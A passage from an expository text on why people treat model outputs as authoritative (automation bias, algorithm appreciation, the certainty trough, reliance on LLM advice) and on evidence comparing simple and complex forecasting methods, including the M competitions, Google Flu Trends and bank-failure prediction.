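These histories are also a biased sample, because people investigate a model after a disaster or a public dispute and rarely write about one that helped a bank avoid a loss. The cases can illustrate how an institution comes to trust a bad estimate, but they don't establish how often complex models fail or whether simpler ones would have done better.

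## Why do users come to treat model outputs as authoritative?

Most of the people who acted on the figures in these cases had not built the models and could not have rebuilt them. Experiments on how individuals respond to impressive material and automated advice explain part of their trust. But doubts about a figure can also disappear as it passes from one office to another, and the law may require officials to produce a figure whether or not anyone believes it. These psychological, organisational and institutional causes often operate together but call for different remedies.

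### Trusting what sounds expert

In the early 1970s, the researchers Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They gave him a false biography as "Dr Fox" and had him fill an hour with double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, with half an hour for discussion. A total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, attended over three occasions. Armstrong (1980) reports in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and that none of them realised it was nonsense.

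The famous study is weak evidence that the audience believed anything. Ware later acknowledged that he and his colleagues had neither tested the listeners nor asked whether they had learned something. In a follow-up, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and the actor delivered each version once with charm and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

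| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Charming | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Charming | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor was charming, the students rated him barely lower for leaving out most of the content. But they also did better on the test after a charming lecture, and those who heard four points delivered well scored the same as those who heard 26 delivered badly. Forty years after the original study, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new students and asked whether they had learned from it. The students enjoyed the lecture but did not think they had learned from it. Dr Fox's original audiences may simply have been polite about a lecture they enjoyed.

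Armstrong, later Green's co-author on the comparison of simple and complex forecasting, looked for the same effect in writing. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing the content, and asked 32 management academics to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. They rated the easy versions lower. The largest gap was 2.9 against 4.6, and the smallest was 3.5 against 3.6. However, two of the papers also had a difficult version, which scored slightly lower than the moderate one. The academics seem to have penalized easy prose more than they rewarded difficult prose.

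*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether a meaningless equation makes readers rate research more highly. Eriksson showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees two real abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the two, chosen at random. The equation made no sense in either abstract, but readers rated the one that contained it 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

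That is a small effect, less than a quarter of the standard deviation, and it varied with the reader's education. The equation raised ratings by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and by 13.9 in a mixed group that included education. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the difference was −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself made the difference, but the pattern is worrying for boards and ministries, whose members may have read hundreds of reports without being able to check the equations in any of them.

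### Following automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. All participants had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, participants who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, participants did it about two times in three.

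Professionals can also defer too readily to model outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%, so experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified most of those images.

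Following a decision aid can be reasonable. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, a doctor who always defers to it will do better than one who never does. Deferring does harm when the doctor has the evidence to catch one of the aid's errors but doesn't look at that evidence.

How much people defer also depends on whether they think a person or a program produced the advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured this by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise. The weight a person gives the advice is

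(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In an experiment where people estimated a stranger's weight, they relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. On average, they moved their estimates about 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it was an algorithm's, and about 30% when they thought it was other people's. For someone who first guessed 140 pounds and then saw advice of 160, that would mean a revised guess of 149 rather than 146. The researchers found the same preference for algorithms in forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction. Even so, people didn't accept the algorithm's advice blindly, since on average they moved less than halfway towards it.

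Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. They also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had reported what looks like the opposite. Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, while others watched a human, both or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Participants who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

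The two findings are compatible because the participants knew different things. Logg's participants mostly had no feedback on the algorithm and relied on their general expectations of algorithms, while Dietvorst's had seen particular forecasts miss. Other differences probably matter as well. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that consumers happily let software plan their routes but resist it in medicine and in tasks that seem subjective. But *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a study that had reported a general preference for human providers, and found that patients preferred the AI once they knew it performed better. Telling people that a system has a better record seems to persuade them, even though watching it make mistakes does not.

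If visible mistakes break users' trust, then trust should last longest where users see no mistakes. A weather app is visibly wrong several times a month. A reactor model that predicts one core melt in 20,000 years, or an energy scenario for 2030 published in 1981, can go decades without a visible mistake. An AI judge may never make a visible mistake, because there is no outcome to check its grades against. Users most need an independent reason to believe the outputs whose errors they are least likely to see.

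People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let participants choose between their own forecasts of students' test scores and an algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even by as little as two percentile points, and their accuracy improved. This helps if the algorithm is good, but if a risk committee's model is bad, being able to make small adjustments may reassure the members without correcting much.

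### How doubt disappears inside an organisation

The person who builds a model usually knows where it is weak. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who interviewed users of the Gaussian copula, had earlier studied the engineers who designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He plotted how uncertain people were about a technology against their distance from producing it. Uncertainty was high among the engineers, who had seen tests go wrong, and among outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise or backed a rival technology. It was lowest among the people in between, who were committed to the programme and used its results without producing them. MacKenzie called this dip in the curve the certainty trough.

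The curve is schematic. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) offers it as a pattern that several pieces of research suggest, and nobody has measured its shape. NASA provides an example. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

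In 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged part of this picture after observing and interviewing climate modellers. A global climate model has many components built at different places, so a scientist who builds one is a user of the others. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users, including some atmospheric scientists, at seeing where their models fell short. An organisation that wants to know a model's weaknesses therefore has to ask not only its builders but also people who know the subject well and have no stake in the model.

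Doubts can get lost even when managers are careful. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which people pass on their conclusions from the evidence but not the evidence itself. Suppose a modeller estimates that an outbreak will fill between 200 and 900 hospital beds, most likely 400, provided the schools stay closed. Her manager reports the figure as about 400 in a memo. An official who knows that the region has 500 beds tells the minister that hospitals will cope. Each has given a busier reader a fair summary, but the minister doesn't know that the range included 900 or that the estimate assumed closed schools.

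Putting caveats in an appendix does little to stop users from treating a model's output as authoritative, as the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study showed. A precise figure doesn't show how much someone left out to produce it, so a minister who sees only the figure would have to suspect that a range existed before asking for it.

### Why officials want numbers

Experts with secure authority often prefer judgement to calculation. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to quantitative rules largely because they face distrust from outsiders. In this view, heavy reliance on numbers is a sign of political weakness. An official who decides by formula gives up discretion but gains some protection against charges of favouritism.

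Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his, describes how people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required a finding that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before the Corps could build it. The same Depression-era laws greatly increased spending on water projects, which attracted more opponents. Electricity companies and railways stood to lose business to public dams and canals, so they sent representatives to congressional hearings. These representatives made the Corps explain how it had sampled, how it had projected freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed.

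The interest rate alone could determine whether a dam got built. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. Discounted at 3% a year, the benefits are worth about $129 million today, or 1.29 times the cost. At 5%, they are worth about $91 million, or 0.91 times the cost. The law would allow the dam at 3% and forbid it at 5%.

Rival agencies were an even bigger problem than the railways. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, describes how the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation fought over which of them should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps,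 President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government developed uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

British experts were better protected. Jerome Ravetz's "In Numbers We Trust", a 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of Victorian actuaries who fended off standard accounts for insurance firms. They argued that the public should rely on their skill and that too much openness would cause needless alarm. But Ravetz blames the same closed style of regulation for much of Britain's failure over mad cow disease.

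Once a rule requires a number, some people gain an interest in its continued use. Staff learn to produce it, consultants sell it, and courts ask whether the agency followed the procedure. An official who turns out to be wrong can defend herself more easily if she followed the required model than if she overrode it. When banks used Value at Risk to set their own capital requirements, they also had a direct financial interest in the number.

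But requiring people to consider a model's output doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges often overrode the recommendation tied to the score, and that the initial change in their decisions faded as they returned to old habits. Required calculations don't always settle disputes either. Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that benefit-cost analysis had not resolved a long dispute over flood control in Washington State's Chehalis Basin and had even contributed to the gridlock.

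Porter's account fits opaque AI systems only partly. The Corps's numbers gained credibility from rules that a hostile railway lawyer could examine line by line. An opaque model can look just as impersonal, since no official appears to have chosen the answer, but it gives the lawyer much less to examine. Agencies that adopt such a model to protect themselves against charges of bias would appear to follow rules without facing the scrutiny that used to come with them.

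### Does a transparent model help its users?

An obvious remedy is to show people how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight characteristics of the apartment. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions.

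People who saw a clear model with two characteristics were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The regression's predictions were badly off for some unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected these predictions less than those who could not. The researchers think the additional numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

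A readable model can help an auditor find its faults without helping a clerk who has a minute per case. In the pneumonia case, specialist researchers discovered the danger to asthmatics by examining the whole model before any hospital relied on it. The apartment study concerned ordinary users making one estimate after another.

Explanations of individual outputs have a mixed record of helping people reject wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving hard mazes followed fewer wrong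 suggestions when the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. Participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation that only makes an answer sound reasonable doesn't help people check it.

### Advice from language models

Language models give fluent reasons for nearly any answer, so they can be as persuasive when wrong as when right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

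Medical knowledge does not prevent users from treating model outputs as authoritative. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already been trained to use AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

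In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. Participants with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

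The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six questions about future events and a language model to consult. One version of the assistant followed the practices of skilled forecasters. Another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates (how often similar events had happened). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both of the stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. When the researchers excluded one question with extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the skilled assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

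People can gain from flawed advice if they would have done worse without it. But the experiment compared average errors over six questions, and an institution may care more about a single forecast that goes badly wrong. Users benefited similarly from the two assistants, which suggests they had trouble telling good forecasting advice from bad.

### What reduces undue reliance

Some of the most promising measures against overreliance make people think before they see the machine's answer, or at least before they accept it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs, in which users had to make their own decision first, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate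 it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

Giving users of language models something they can verify can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Steyvers and colleagues narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy by changing the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence. This approach depends on the model's confidence being informative, which also needs to be tested.

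Seeing an aid fail also helps, as the work on algorithm aversion would suggest. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could. It is hard to show people enough mistakes to keep them checking without putting them off an aid that performs better than they do.

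In a second study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same effect. Employers therefore have to be careful about what they ask staff to justify. A bank that questions its risk managers only when they depart from the model gives them a reason to stop checking it.

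## Do complex forecasting methods predict better than simple ones?

Researchers can test whether complex methods usually forecast worse than simple ones by applying both to the same past data and comparing their errors on later events. Such tests are better evidence than famous failures, which can't show how complex models usually perform. Green and Armstrong found 97 such comparisons in 32 papers for their 2015 review, and the simple method did at least as well as the complex one in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave enough figures to measure the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

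| Kind of method | Comparisons | Simple as good or better | Extra error of complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation from past values | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Models of causes | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combining forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

In one of the causal studies, the dean of a pharmacy college wanted a better way to predict students' final grades. The college used an index of seven variables, which staff had weighted by judgement. Researchers tried multiple regression, stepwise regression (in which a program picks the variables) and a neural network, but none gave a meaningful improvement.

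### How far to trust the count

Green and Armstrong define a method as simple if its users can explain it, but they themselves rated the methods in these studies. They call their assessments "crude" because the studies defined simplicity differently, and they don't claim that the 27% figure is definitive or that they found every relevant paper. They repeatedly asked colleagues for contrary evidence, but most of the suggested studies equated complexity with the number of variables, which put them outside the review's definition. The researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disagreed with how the review interpreted their results.

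The comparisons also cover very different kinds of methods and problems. In one, the method counted as simple was to have people act out the parties to a conflict and use their decisions as the forecast. These forecasts had 47% less error than those of game theory experts, but that result has little bearing on whether a bank should use a neural network.

The 81 also include ties. Counting them is fair if the question is whether added complexity is justified, since a complex method that only matches a simple one hasn't improved accuracy. But a tie is not evidence that complexity makes forecasts worse.

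In several cases the review compares a few simple methods with the average of many complex ones. Suppose a simple method has an error of 10 and three complex ones have errors of 8, 12 and 16. The complex methods are 20% worse on average, but the best of them is 20% better than the simple method. How much this matters depends on whether anyone could have picked the best one in advance.

Green and Armstrong also count combined forecasts and Andreas Graefe's 27-variable election model as simple. Graefe's model had 29% less error than the most accurate of the regressions that supplied its variables. This result favors simplicity under Green and Armstrong's definition, but it favors complexity if complexity is measured by the number of variables.

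### The dispute over the Golden Rule

The commentaries in the same journal issue addressed a companion article by Armstrong, Green and Graefe. They proposed a "Golden Rule" of forecasting, which is to be conservative, meaning consistent with everything already known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Their recommendations included reducing trends and the weights in causal models when the evidence for them is uncertain.

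Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, looked for counterexamples in 998 monthly series of business and economic data. They tested simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts with an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight, and ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and past errors. A program chose the structure of the ARIMA models. On series where the methods' relative performance had been stable, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than the simpler methods.

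The best method overall was to remove seasonal swings and then apply a damped trend, which continues a series' recent growth but gradually flattens it. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) pointed out in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* that this method follows most of their guidelines and beat ARIMA in all eight classes of series. Advocates of simple methods and advocates of complex ones could therefore both cite the result. It does show that allowing for trends and seasons was worth the added complexity, because only the damped trend and ARIMA beat the no-change benchmark on series that had them.

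Fildes and Petropoulos also forecast American gasoline prices from housing starts, unemployment, and earlier prices of gasoline and crude oil. They compared an ordinary regression with a version that gave all four variables equal weight. With 24 months of data, equal weights were slightly better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse beyond that. With 60 or 108 months, the regression was clearly better. Estimating four separate weights well required more than two years of data, and five years were enough.

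Other commentators questioned how widely the rule applies. Paul Goodwin doubted that one theory could unify the field, and Everette Gardner, who had done much of the research on damped trends, objected that no comparative study supported one of the guidelines about them. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, raised the problem of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues answered that regressions are especially likely to miss such events because they tend to leave out causes that have hardly varied in the past.

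### The M competitions

The best-known tests of forecasting methods are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started after statisticians refused to believe his finding that simple methods did well. In most of them, the organisers hold back the latest part of each time series and score the forecasts against it. The percentages for the first three competitions come from Green and Armstrong.

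| Competition | Results | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 series | Simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 series, mostly from companies | Simple methods had 27% less error |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 series | Simple methods had about 1% less error |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 series | A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won |
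| M5 | 2020 | About 42,000 series of Walmart sales | Machine learning took the top places |
| M6 | 2023 | Relative returns on 100 stocks and funds | 23% of teams beat a forecast of equal chances |

Green and Armstrong think the gap closed in M3 because contestants had learned which simple methods were hard to beat and entered versions of them. The most accurate M3 method, Theta, looked complicated when its inventors presented it. In 2003 Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that it produces the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing with half the series' long-run trend added.

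Neural networks did badly for a long time. In a follow-up competition that used 111 of the M3 series, the typical network was 4% less accurate than a forecast of no change. Even in M4, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the average of three exponential smoothing methods. But the winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was nearly 10% more accurate than that average.

Smyl's entry succeeded largely because it learned from many series at once. Five years of monthly sales provide only 60 observations, and a network with thousands of weights will fit the noise in them. A thousand such series provide 60,000 observations. If growth tends to fade in similar ways across products, while each month's random variation differs, a network trained on all of them (a "global model") can learn the shared pattern, and the random variation largely cancels out. Smyl's hybrid used exponential smoothing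 to estimate each series' own level and seasonality, and a network trained across series to learn how they develop. Global models worked in M4 even though the series did not cover the same dates, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) note in *The M6 forecasting competition*.

M5 suited global models much better. Walmart supplied prices, promotions and more than 50 million daily sales observations, covering about 3,000 products in ten stores over more than five years. Most of the leading teams used LightGBM, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The winner was about 22% more accurate than the organisers' best statistical benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. But only about 7.5% of the 5,500 teams beat that benchmark.

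Every four weeks for a year, contestants in the M6 competition forecast live markets by giving the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would finish in the top fifth by return, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark assigned each fifth a 20% probability. Lower scores are better, and the scoring rule penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The benchmark scores 0.16, while picking a fifth at random and giving it a 100% probability scores 0.32 on average.

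Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat the benchmark over the year and three beat it every month. Some of the failures may reflect neglect, since only 26 teams submitted something new each time and 39 never updated their first entry. But share returns are also much harder to forecast than grocery demand. When investors notice a pattern in prices, they trade on it and tend to remove it, whereas shoppers don't change their habits because Walmart has noticed a pattern in them.

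### A neural network for aftershocks

A large earthquake changes the stress in the rock around it, which helps determine where aftershocks will occur. In a 2018 *Nature* paper, Phoebe DeVries, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Brendan Meade used a neural network to predict these locations. They divided the ground around past earthquakes into cubes five kilometres across, calculated how each earthquake had changed the stress in each cube, and recorded whether an aftershock followed there. They trained the network on some of the earthquakes and tested it on others.

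Each cube had twelve inputs, made from the six numbers that describe a change in stress. They passed through six layers of 50 units. Each unit has one weight for every input it receives and one constant, which gives

(12 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13,451 parameters.

The network achieved an AUROC of 0.85 on the test earthquakes, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress change, a standard measure of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping.

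A year later, also in *Nature*, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a two-parameter logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit of a neural network. It used each cube's distance from the fault and the fault's average slip. Aftershocks cluster near the fault, and a bigger slip spreads them further. Stress changes are also largest beside a fault that has slipped a long way, so the network's inputs had contained this information indirectly.

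The 2018 comparison used a poor baseline. The score of 0.85 would have shown no gain over a model based on distance and slip, and it looked like a breakthrough only because the baseline scored 0.58. The measure also made both models look more skilful than they were, because it is easy to rank a cube next to the fault above one 80 kilometres away.

DeVries and colleagues themselves reported that any one of three basic measures of the change in stress, such as the largest change in shear, accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network was therefore of some use as a research tool, because it helped them find measures that worked far better than the standard one. Once they had those measures, they could make forecasts without the network's 13,000 parameters.

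### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

In 2008, Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but its figures arrived a week or two late. Google's engineers checked 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 that together matched them best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by accident. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rise and fall with flu because both have a winter season, and the engineers had to remove them by hand.

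Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, so its engineers revised the model. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, the revised model's estimate was almost twice the CDC's figure. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had contributed, for example by suggesting related searches to people who had looked up a symptom. The model relied on the relationship between searches and flu staying the same from year to year.

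Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only the latest available CDC figure for the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu. If that figure is 3%, the rule predicts 3% now. For 2007 to 2015, they reported an average error of 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Other forecasters objected that a single data series can't support a general conclusion about simple rules and machine learning.

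The search data did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that in the weeks after Google Flu Trends was built, its average error was 0.49, compared with 0.31 for a projection from old CDC data and 0.23 for a combination of the two. Google's mistake was to replace the simple baseline with its model instead of combining them.

### Predicting which banks will fail

Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital requirement depends on how risky its assets are. Supervisors or the bank's own models give each kind of asset a risk weight, and the bank divides its capital by the weighted total. The leverage ratio is much cruder, as it divides capital by total assets. The two can rank banks in opposite orders:

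| | Assets | Capital | Average risk weight | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $1,000 billion | $40 billion | 30% | 4% | 13.3% |
| Bank B | $1,000 billion | $60 billion | 60% | 6% | 10% |

Bank A looks safer if the weights are right. If its supposedly safe assets turn out to be mortgage securities that lose 5% of their value, it fails and Bank B survives.

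Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the leverage ratio with the more complex risk-weighted capital ratio in their 2012 speech "The dog and the frisbee". The title refers to the idea that a dog catches a frisbee by following a simple rule, without solving equations. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, a low leverage ratio before the financial crisis was strongly related to failure during it, but the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically significant relationship with failure. The Basel agreement on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in its first version to 616 in its third.

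In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), David Aikman and colleagues studied 116 banks that had held more than $100 billion in assets in 2006. They found that leverage distinguished the banks that failed from those that survived more accurately than risk-weighted capital did. They also tested methods of setting capital requirements in simulations where the true risks were known. Simple methods often did better than complex ones when data were scarce or extreme losses were common.

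This evidence comes mostly from a single crisis, in which the assets with the lowest risk weights did unusually badly. Banks in many countries had also spent years trying to improve their risk-weighted ratios, because regulators enforced them, while few had a reason to manipulate their leverage. The leverage ratio might predict less well once regulators relied on it, since banks could then hold riskier assets without needing more capital.

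A 2000 study by Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supports a more moderate conclusion. They studied American bank failures from around 1990 and found that simple ratios predicted failure as well as the risk-weighted ratio over the next year or two, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Those banks were mostly smaller, and hundreds of them failed, which gave the researchers far more evidence than the 2008 crisis provides.

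### The "virtue of complexity"

Finance professors usually predict stock returns with only a few variables because the data are noisy. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued that a model with more parameters than observations can predict returns better than a small one, and that researchers should use the largest model they can.

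The researchers started with 15 standard predictors, such as interest rates and dividend yields. They created up to 12,000 new variables by taking random weighted sums of these predictors and applying a sine or cosine to each sum. They then fitted a coefficient to each variable using only twelve months of market returns, forecast the next month's return, and repeated this through decades of data.

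With 12,000 coefficients and twelve observations, countless combinations fit the past perfectly. The researchers chose among possible fits with ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² + zΣβⱼ²,

where rₜ is the actual return in month t, r̂ₜ is the model's estimate, βⱼ is the coefficient on variable j, and z sets the penalty on large coefficients. With about twelve variables and hardly any penalty, there is only one way to fit the data exactly, and it may need huge coefficients that produce wild forecasts. With thousands of variables, the program can spread the work over many tiny coefficients, and the forecasts become more stable. Error can therefore fall again as a model grows past the number of observations.

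Kelly and colleagues used each forecast to decide how much to invest in the market the following month. The strategy's risk-adjusted returns generally improved as the number of variables grew. The strategy also reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the period.

In 2025 several economists disputed what this showed. Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago pointed out that when variables greatly outnumber observations, the forecast is just a weighted sum of the twelve past returns:

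r̂ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂.

The weight on a month depends on how closely its interest rates, dividend yields and other predictors resemble today's. These change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen and sell after it has fallen, a strategy known as momentum. It also takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls, and it produced the same momentum strategy and lost money. The method would have followed momentum whatever the returns were, and this happened to be profitable in the American market.

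Daniel Buncic traced much of the apparent benefit of complexity to choices in the experiment's design, including leaving out the constant term that an ordinary regression would have. Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi argued that errors in the predictors limit the gains from using a larger model.

Kelly and Malamud defended their position in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), arguing mainly that nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns. Every model is therefore an approximation, and a larger one can come closer to the truth if the penalty controls its coefficients. The mathematics is sound under their assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn anything from twelve monthly returns, which is the question in Nagel's experiment. The natural baseline was a volatility-adjusted momentum strategy. If that strategy performs as well as the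 large model, the model's 12,000 coefficients are a needlessly complicated way to compute twelve weights.

### Data, noise and stability

Forecasters need more observations when the data are noisier. Suppose a signal raises the expected return on shares by 0.25 percentage points a month, and monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of an average over n months is 5 ÷ √n points, so it would take 1,600 months, or 133 years, for this one simple effect to reach twice its standard error. Learning how a dozen effects interact would take far longer, and the market would have changed many times by then. A supermarket chain can collect more useful evidence in a week about the effect of a price cut.

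When data are scarce, a rule that estimates nothing from the data has an advantage. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a study of how companies tell which customers have stopped buying. A statistical model estimated purchasing and dropout rates from 40 weeks of transactions and then predicted the next 40. The competing rule treated customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a period that experienced managers had chosen, such as nine months.

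| Industry | Statistical model | Managers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 75% correct | 83% correct |
| Airline | 74% correct | 77% correct |
| Music | 77% correct | 77% correct |

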